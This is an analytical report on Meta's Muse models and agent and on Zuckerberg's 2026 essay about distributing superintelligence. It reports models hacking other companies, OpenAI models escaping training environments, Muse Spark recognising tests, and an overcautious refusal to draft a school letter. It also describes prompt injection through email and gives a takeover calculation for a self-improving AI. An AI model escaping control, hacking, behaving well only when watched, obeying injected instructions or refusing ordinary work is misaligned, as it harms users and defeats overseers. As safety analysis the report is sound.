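| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic | 36 | $0.41 |

Meta may have dropped because the new index takes 60% of its weight from tests with private questions or answers, which developers can't easily prepare for. At the launch, Meta had argued that Muse Wonder Full was especially good at unfamiliar tasks. For a given score on tasks Meta had targeted in the last phase of training, Muse Wonder Full did better than Muse Spark 1.3 on tasks it had not targeted. Meta credited Muse Wonder Full's larger base model. But this comparison covers only two Meta models, so it doesn't show that Muse Wonder Full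 generalises as well as Claude or GPT.

The new index also has more research science and a harder coding test, so Meta's models may be weaker in those subjects. They do better at office work. Muse Wonder Full had the highest score of any model on GDP.pdf, one of the index's three tests of knowledge work, though it fully passed only 33% of the tasks. Both explanations probably contribute.

Muse Wonder is also expensive for its performance. GPT-6.1 Sol scores 11 points more at less than a fifth of the cost. Meta's small model, Muse Ember, is much more competitive, matching Claude Haiku 5.5 at about a third of the cost. Its main weakness is knowledge. It answered only 21% of factual questions correctly and declined to answer 64%, though declining so often also means it makes up answers less often than Haiku. Its low cost and its tendency to decline rather than guess suit Meta, which has billions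 of users, most of whom don't pay.

In well under two years, Meta went from having no reasoning model to selling one that performs close to its competitors' models. It still trails Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which have each released newer models since these tests.

### The Muse agent

Meta launched the Muse agent on 8 September 2026. It is the first product Meta built to match the description in Zuckerberg's letter. A personal agent acts for its user across accounts and devices instead of only answering questions. MSL made a prototype early in 2026, inspired by OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. Zuckerberg told Cheeky Pint that before Muse worked, he had used OpenClaw to coach him in mixed martial arts.

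The team spent about seven months making the prototype reliable, and Meta delayed the launch to work on safety and security. Agents are harder to secure than chatbots, which can usually do no more than give a bad answer when tricked. An agent that reads email also reads messages from strangers, who can hide instructions in them, such as to forward the user's bank statements. If the agent mistakes the hidden text for a request from its user, it may obey.

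Meta's main protection is to run each person's agent on a separate virtual machine, a simulated computer on Meta's servers with its own browser. *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* (Schenck, 2026) reported that a second agent, Sentinel, checks that Muse does nothing the user hasn't approved. The virtual machine should stop a problem from spreading between users, but it cannot by itself stop a deceived agent from misusing an account the user has connected, so security also depends heavily on how well Sentinel works.

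Users write to Muse in its own app or on WhatsApp. According to *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026), it can send an email, book travel, fill in forms, negotiate, and work on longer projects such as a year's exercise plan or a new business. Wang has his agent buy obscure teas from small farms in Taiwan and Japan every week. Zuckerberg put cameras in his gym, and Muse picks out still images and criticises his balance in the one-minute break between rounds. He has complained to it that 30 seconds is too slow. Muse writes its own image-processing software for this task, which he never sees.

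All of this requires a lot of personal data. Albergotti (2026), in *Meta launches Muse AI assistant*, compared Muse to a computer on Meta's servers that can control a person's email, calendar and health information. Constantin (2026), in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*, reported that Meta promised to keep conversations with Muse away from advertising. Users have to trust the company to keep that promise, since its advertising business would profit from knowing what people plan to buy.

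Zuckerberg told investors on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse accounts in about six weeks. John Collison, the podcast's host, thought Muse might be the fastest-growing AI app so far. That is doubtful, since ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after its launch, though it was available in far more countries. Zuckerberg's figure also counts accounts rather than active users, so it may include people who tried Muse once and left.

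### The letter's promises compared with the product

In his letter, Zuckerberg promised an AI that knows its user deeply, and Muse comes closest to that. It learns from conversations and from any accounts the user connects. Meta also trained Muse Wonder to carry details from one conversation to the next and recall them when they are relevant, which the company calls Active Memory.

Muse also helps people pursue their goals, at least practical ones. No one knows whether people reach more of their goals with it, and the most detailed accounts come from the two executives in charge. There is even less evidence that it makes anyone a better friend or gives them more adventures.

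Zuckerberg also predicted that people would spend less time in productivity software and more time creating and connecting. But Meta now sells productivity software itself, promoting Muse Wonder for coding, legal work, finance and insurance claims, much like the competitors whose focus on work he had criticised. Muse might save people time on these tasks, but Meta has shown no figures on how they use the time saved.

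In the letter, Zuckerberg expected glasses to become people's main computing devices, but Muse launched as a phone app and a WhatsApp contact. His own boxing-style coaching depends on cameras fixed in his gym rather than glasses.

Meta is still far from reaching "everyone." At launch, Muse was available only to adults in the US, and 10 million accounts is about 0.3% of the 3.4 billion people who used Meta's apps every day in mid-2025. Subscribers will also get Muse Wonder in the agent before other users. These are normal limits for a new product, and Meta could remove most of them.

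The promise of superintelligence is the furthest from being kept. Muse is superintelligent only in the weak sense of being a very good assistant that knows its user. It does not meet Bostrom's definition or the one Zuckerberg gave investors. Meta's models are not better than people at everything, and better models are available.

### Open weights, from Llama to Muse Spark Open

Meta had published the weights of its Llama models, although its licence required the largest companies to ask permission. In July 2025 the New York Times reported that MSL's leaders were discussing a closed model. Zuckerberg wrote in his letter that month that Meta would be careful about what it open-sourced. The two further Llama versions he had promised in the June memo had not appeared by January 2026.

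Muse Spark was closed when it launched in April. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called this a pivot from Meta's earlier strategy. Zuckerberg said the same day that the Muse family would include new open-source models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). Meta released one in August, Muse Glimmer, under an Apache licence that lets almost anyone use and change it, even commercially.

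On 15 October, three days after launching Muse Wonder, Meta published the weights of a much larger model, Muse Spark Open. The title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies it as Muse Spark 1.2. It has 816 billion parameters but uses only 42 billion at each step. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) stresses that people can run it at home on two Apple Mac Studios. Each needs 512 gigabytes of memory, so this setup is for enthusiasts and small firms. The licence is free for many developers but limits commercial use.

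The "US" in that title matters because the two highest-scoring models with published weights later in October were both Chinese. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 each scored 32 on the new Intelligence Index.

Meta kept Muse Wonder closed. Wang cited security and performance as the reasons (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). The security concern is serious because Meta cannot recall published weights or stop someone from training the safeguards out of them. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training for this reason, but others can try to undo it. Meta also has a commercial reason to keep its best model closed, since it now charges for access to it.

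Meta now publishes the weights of small models and older large ones, and sells the newest. Muse Spark 1.2 was already behind Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder when Meta released its weights. Publishing weights gives users more control than a fully closed policy would, but the Muse agent still runs on Meta's servers.

### Capital spending

Meta spent about $72 billion on capital projects in 2025, mostly data centres and the equipment in them. In January 2026 it forecast $115 billion to $135 billion for the year. By October it had raised the bottom of the range to $135 billion, nearly twice the 2025 total, according to EconoTimes' *Meta’s $74.5 Billion Fourth-Quarter Revenue Midpoint Exceeds Analysts’ Average* (2026).

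Zuckerberg committed to much of this spending before he knew whether the new models would work. He recalled on Cheeky Pint that at the end of 2025 the company was preparing to spend "$100 billion, $200 billion" although "we haven't seen the models yet", and that he asked Wang whether he was sure.

Meta can afford the spending, but it has become much less profitable. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue rose 26% to $64.6 billion while costs rose 68%, and Meta reported that its operating margin had halved from 40% to 20%. Gerut (2026), in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, also pointed to billions of dollars in legal settlements as a cause. Some of the new computing capacity serves the AI that chooses posts and advertisements rather than MSL. But accounting rules spread the cost of a data centre over its useful life, so most of the money Meta spent in 2026 will reduce its profits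 in later years.

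## The 2026 essay on distributing superintelligence and the dispute over control

Zuckerberg gave safety two sentences in his July 2025 letter, but made it the main subject of Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay of about 6,500 words dated 10 August 2026. He argues that the greatest danger is a few people, companies or governments, or an AI itself, holding the power of superintelligence alone, and he proposes giving that power to everyone.

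"Humanity is not a monoculture," he writes, and no technology can align with everyone's opposing interests at once. A single superintelligence would have to put some values above others, so it could not be benevolent to everyone. But people and institutions with competing interests check each other, as they do in a democracy. He concludes that the safest course is for everyone to have a superintelligence that works towards their own goals.

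Zuckerberg is right that people's values conflict, but a single superintelligence could in principle serve people who disagree, as governments do, partly by leaving many decisions to individuals. People who disagree about politics or religion still agree that they don't want to die, and the fear that AI could kill everyone doesn't depend on whose values it favours. The essay's better argument is that trusting an absolute power to be benevolent has gone badly throughout history. That is a strong reason not to build one all-powerful system, but a weaker reason to build billions of very powerful ones, because there are other options, such as binding regulation, outside audits and limits on the most dangerous capabilities.

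### Lawyers, hackers and biologists

Zuckerberg argues that competing interests keep each other in check, using the example of a superintelligent lawyer. If only one person had such a lawyer, they would have an unfair advantage in court, even when they were in the wrong. If everyone had one, he argues, justice would be fairer than it is today, when one side often has more skill and money.

This is Zuckerberg's most convincing example, but it depends on a court, where both sides argue before an independent judge under rules that the state enforces. Many conflicts have no such judge. The lawyers might also be unequal. Zuckerberg plans a free version for billions of people and an auction for those who want to pay for more compute, so a rich litigant could still buy more help. But the gap might be smaller than it is now, since many people today can't afford a lawyer at all.

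In the second experiment, one person has a cybersecurity superintelligence and can break into almost any system. If everyone had one, Zuckerberg expects defenders to use it to strengthen every system. He points out that open-source software has become more secure because many people look for its faults. One objection is that an attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw, and many organisations are slow to update their software. Zuckerberg answers that superintelligence will eventually make most of the world's code verifiably secure. Until then, he wants AI companies to help the government protect critical systems.

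That is sensible, but Zuckerberg concedes that wide distribution won't be enough at first. He also writes that defenders "must always have a greater balance of power and resources" than bad actors, and in some cases more advanced models. The police and the military would then have better AI than the public, so his safety plan depends partly on unequal power.

The attacker's advantage is probably greatest in biology. A company can distribute a software patch within hours, but a new vaccine takes months to develop, manufacture and give to people, while the disease keeps spreading. Zuckerberg replies that bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely caused serious trouble, perhaps because there is little money in it. He would restrict physical materials, which he expects to be easier to control than knowledge, and speed up approval of new treatments.

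Both measures would help, but the historical record is weak evidence if attackers mainly lacked skill, which a superintelligent biologist would supply. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax in Tokyo in 1993 and is not known to have made anyone ill, largely because it used a harmless vaccine strain. Zuckerberg also proposes to change course if harmful examples appear. This is reasonable for dangers that start small, but the first engineered pandemic could already be catastrophic. Yank-Jacobs (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg’s race to the bottom*, objected more generally that everyone, "good, evil, or ambivalent", would have something like a "machine god" in their pocket.

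### Who controls the computers

Spreading agents widely does not necessarily spread power, because the agents need compute to run. In *Zuckerberg's AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute*, Goodman (2026) argued that every personal agent will depend on the few companies that own the compute, and that these companies will decide how to divide it. She wrote that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle reportedly own more than 70% of the world's AI compute, and that Meta is trying to catch up. Yank-Jacobs gave a lower figure of two-thirds for five companies including Meta. The estimates conflict, but in both, a few companies own most of the compute.

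Goodman proposes regulating compute as the US has long regulated other concentrated networks and utilities. Companies might have to serve customers without discrimination, connect their systems to competitors', or act as common carriers, like telephone companies, which carry anyone's calls on the same terms. Such rules would limit Meta's power over its users much more than a promise to distribute AI widely would.

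Zuckerberg's best reply is open weights, which let people run a model without Meta's permission, but Meta keeps its best model closed. In *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026), Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future agreed with Zuckerberg that open-source AI is important. But he said that only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's systems, even fully open ones.

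A billion agents running the same model are likely to share its faults, so they would be poor at catching each other's mistakes. Zuckerberg partly anticipates this problem when he writes that several labs, whose models have different values, could check each other. In that case, much of the protection would come from competition between a few large companies rather than between individuals.

### Alignment with the user

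Zuckerberg defines alignment as making sure agents share "a person's goals and values, not our company's". He complains that most labs use alignment to enforce one central set of values. His example is a leading model that refused to help write a letter to prospective parents at a school on the grounds that standardised testing is unethical. If his account is accurate, the refusal was silly, and he is right that an assistant shouldn't impose its maker's opinions on ordinary choices.

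Under Zuckerberg's definition, an agent could be perfectly aligned with a user who wants to commit fraud. He therefore makes an exception for "important legal and safety boundaries", which Meta would mostly set for models on its own servers.

He then argues that people won't adopt agents they don't trust, so if billions of people use and scrutinise personal superintelligence agents, "then we will have solved alignment to individuals' interests". But adoption doesn't show that an agent is trustworthy, because people can be wrong about whether a product serves them. A superintelligent agent would be especially hard to judge because its users often couldn't understand its work. It might also behave well only while it expected someone to check, and Apollo Research had already found that Muse Spark was unusually good at recognising tests.

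Zuckerberg could answer that billions of users will notice problems that a small safety team would miss. Users probably will notice common, visible problems, such as an agent that books the wrong flight or favours an advertiser, but they are much less likely to catch rare failures or deliberate deception in time.

### What a hundredfold gain would do

Zuckerberg himself raises the hardest case for the theory, an AI that would improve its own efficiency until it got 100 times or more intelligence out of each gigawatt of power. Such a system could have more effective compute than everyone else combined, even with a small part of the world's compute.

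The share it would need is easy to calculate. Suppose the system runs on a share *s* of the world's compute and uses it *m* times as efficiently as everyone else. Its effective compute is *s* × *m*, and everyone else's is 1 − *s*. The system has more than all the others together when

*s* > 1 / (1 + *m*).

For *m* = 100, this is 1/101, or about 1%.

Zuckerberg's answer is to commit the "significant majority" of compute to people's own goals. He does not call for a ban on recursive self-improvement, and he wants Meta to do enough of it to remain competitive because he thinks any lab that doesn't will fall behind. He doesn't specify a percentage, but if the majority were 80%, a lab with a tenth of the world's compute would still have 2% of the world total left for self-improvement, twice the 1% threshold. To stay below the threshold, that lab would have to commit more than 90% of its compute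 to people, and a larger lab would have to commit a larger share.

The pledge works much better if the lab quickly shares each improvement with its users. If the same lab ran everyone's agents with the new methods, the 80% serving people would also become 100 times as effective, and would still outweigh the self-improving part by four to one. Zuckerberg would presumably want this, since he says the most dangerous scenario is one where labs keep powerful models for themselves. But he sets no deadline for sharing improvements, and a lab might want to keep its largest advantage secret.

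Rivals could also restore the balance by making the same discovery or copying it. The outcome then depends on how far ahead the leading system is by the time they do. The table assumes that rivals are three months behind and uses two invented rates of improvement.

| Situation | Leader's advantage | Share of world compute needed to outweigh everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Only one system has the hundredfold gain | 100 times | 1% |
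| Efficiency doubles every month, rivals three months behind | 8 times | 11% |
| Efficiency doubles every year, rivals three months behind | 1.2 times | 46% |
| Rivals have the same gain | None | 50% |

Zuckerberg writes that AI companies copy innovations within months, which would be fast enough if progress were slow, but that even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable". He defends distillation, a way of copying a model by training another on its outputs. But rivals can't distil a system that its owner uses only internally. The calculation also treats effective compute as power, although a system might need money, equipment or human help before it could use its intelligence. So the 1% figure illustrates how fragile the balance could be, and is not a prediction of a takeover at that point.

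Zuckerberg makes the problem worse by writing that any AI that recursively improves itself is "by definition" pursuing its own goals. This isn't necessarily true, because people could set the goals. But if he believes it, he is willing to let such a system run as long as people hold more power overall and labs watch it carefully. After a hundredfold gain, people might no longer hold more power.

The example also weakens his case that AI will leave plenty of jobs. He argues that compute will always be finite, so using it for valuable inventions will make more sense than using it to automate existing work. If each gigawatt produced 100 times as much intelligence, automating an office job would take a hundredth of the power, and many more jobs would be cheap enough to automate.

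### The safeguards and what Meta has carried out

In the essay, Meta announced that it was setting up a process for its independent board to approve the safety criteria for model releases and review whether each release meets them. Zuckerberg wrote that no one, including him, should decide alone how to deploy superintelligence. The board is a limited check on him because he controls a majority of Meta's shareholder votes and can replace its directors. The board also reviews only releases, but the danger in the hundredfold example comes from a system that a lab may never release.

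Zuckerberg also proposed that leading labs provide the government with technical staff and intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Officials could then find and repair weaknesses in critical systems before the model's release, without delaying it. A checkpoint may lack abilities the model gains later in training, but it would still give the government more warning than waiting for the finished model.

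Zuckerberg's third proposal was a fully private mode for personal agents, in which even Meta could not see a user's information. This would protect people from both the company and the state. It would also make misuse harder to detect, although he wants labs to help law enforcement identify bad actors. Meta could still train the model to refuse dangerous requests in private mode, but it would know less about how often the model complied anyway.

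Five weeks later, Zuckerberg (2026) posted a list on X of what Meta had done for safety. He mentioned the delay to the Muse agent and the use of independent evaluators "in several areas", and he said Meta had made the compute commitment. He did not mention the board, the government checkpoints or the private mode, and he again gave no percentage for compute. The delay and the evaluators are real steps, but outsiders cannot verify the compute commitment until Meta publishes how it divides its capacity. The promise to resume open-source releases is the easiest to confirm, and Meta kept it with Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open.

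### The August break-in and the dispute over pacing

Chan and Ortutay reported for the Associated Press that a Meta model had hacked another company days before the essay appeared. Zuckerberg doesn't mention the hack in the essay. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety non-profit, said there had been at least three such incidents involving models from Meta and other developers. He asked why Meta thought anyone could control something "exponentially smarter, faster, and more capable", and called for a pause on advanced AI development.

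The incident is evidence against relying on Meta's ability to control its models. The balance-of-power theory also depends on that ability, because an agent can't strengthen its user's position if it does things that its developer and user never wanted. The incident doesn't refute the theory, which concerns a future in which everyone has strong AI.

In September 2026 Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk, who ran xAI, all called for "pacing" AI development. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* that concern had grown after OpenAI models escaped their training environments and carried out two hacks that summer. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, had also warned that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Amodei did not want a complete halt. He argued that companies were using only 5% or 10% of the value that existing AI could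 provide, so they could gain more from it even if progress froze, and slowing down would sacrifice less than it seemed.

Zuckerberg replied in his 15 September post that every lab already has the responsibility, incentive and ability to move at a safe pace. He argued that customers won't want misaligned agents and that labs face "significant liability" if their models cause harm. He pointed out that Meta had delayed Muse for several months without asking its competitors to do the same. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, took a similar view the same day, saying that companies should pause if they find a product unsafe and otherwise "run as fast as they can".

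The Muse delay is good evidence that a company will sometimes hold back a release voluntarily, and Meta still attracted millions of users. But customers mainly punish a company for harm to themselves. A person planning a cyberattack may be satisfied with an agent that does what they ask, and the victims are not that company's customers. Liability covers some of that harm, but no company could pay for a global catastrophe, and a court case afterwards would not undo it.

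Zuckerberg's own essay also makes the best argument for coordination. If a lab that avoids self-improvement falls behind, and a two-month lead is extremely valuable, then a careful lab loses a lot by slowing down alone. It would lose less if the others agreed to slow down too. Zuckerberg accepts that labs should "coordinate and adjust" if a self-improving AI shows signs of harmful behaviour, so he disagrees with Amodei mostly about whether to wait for such signs. He also worries that slowing American labs would let China overtake them, which is a serious objection to a purely American agreement.

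Yank-Jacobs feared that Meta would now put competitive pressure on safer companies. Anthropic hopes to start a "race to the top" by setting high safety standards that its rivals have to match. If Meta gains ground through speed and scale instead, companies that spend more time on safety risk falling behind. Yank-Jacobs also noted that Zuckerberg had written the AI safety statement that the heads of the labs signed at the White House in September. Yank-Jacobs called the statement toothless, though President Trump called it "morally binding".

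### Wang's warning

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open for 167 years. Two days later Wang wrote on X that "superintelligence is arriving" and that models will clearly be intelligent enough to automate all AI research. He said it is hard to imagine humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *'Superintelligence is arriving'*). He was equally doubtful that people could control a superintelligence a thousand times as capable as they are.

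Wang reasoned that AI research is far less demanding than proving the Riemann hypothesis, so a model that can prove the hypothesis can probably do the research. Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* that Wang saw the remaining obstacles as specialist know-how, "plumbing" and experiments. The proof is strong evidence that models can have the necessary ideas. It is weaker evidence about how fast the research would go, since checking a proof takes little compute, whereas testing an idea in AI research can mean training a large model.

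He also criticised what he called lazy thinking in the industry, the belief that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only problem is building it safely. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," he wrote. He wanted the industry to leave its "default path" but, as Kanchwala noted, did not say whether Meta was on it.

The post got more than eight million views within half a day and alarmed people on both sides of American politics. Jon Favreau, President Obama's former chief speechwriter, called it "madness" and wanted elected officials to stop the labs from handing control to machines. The conservative commentator Megyn Kelly asked how many more warnings people needed. Giella (2026) reported in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, called for a pause on advanced AI development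 and a ban on superintelligence.

Wang replied to Favreau, saying he had meant the path was not inevitable. He said Meta was investing more in safety every day, and cited the Muse delay and Zuckerberg's call for all labs to devote the "vast majority" of compute to people and customers. Neither Lichtenberg nor Giella reported a reply from Zuckerberg.

Wang and Zuckerberg agree that self-improving AI could escape human control, that people should gain power from AI rather than lose it, and that most compute should serve people. They differ on whether distributing superintelligence widely would be enough to keep people safe. Zuckerberg thinks people can stay safe even alongside an AI with its own goals, as long as the balance of power favours people. Wang doubts that people could control a vastly superior superintelligence at all, and giving one to everyone would not resolve that doubt. Zuckerberg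 also argues that a lab must pursue self-improvement or fall behind, which is close to the sense of inevitability that Wang criticised.

Wang's phrase "fully unconstrained" leaves room for self-improvement within limits, which he didn't specify. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote of the wider debate that "'Handover is not the plan' is not a plan", arguing that there will be strong pressure to hand over control once superintelligence exists. The measures Wang cited in his defence don't supply the missing limits, since Meta had adopted or announced them before he called for a change of course.
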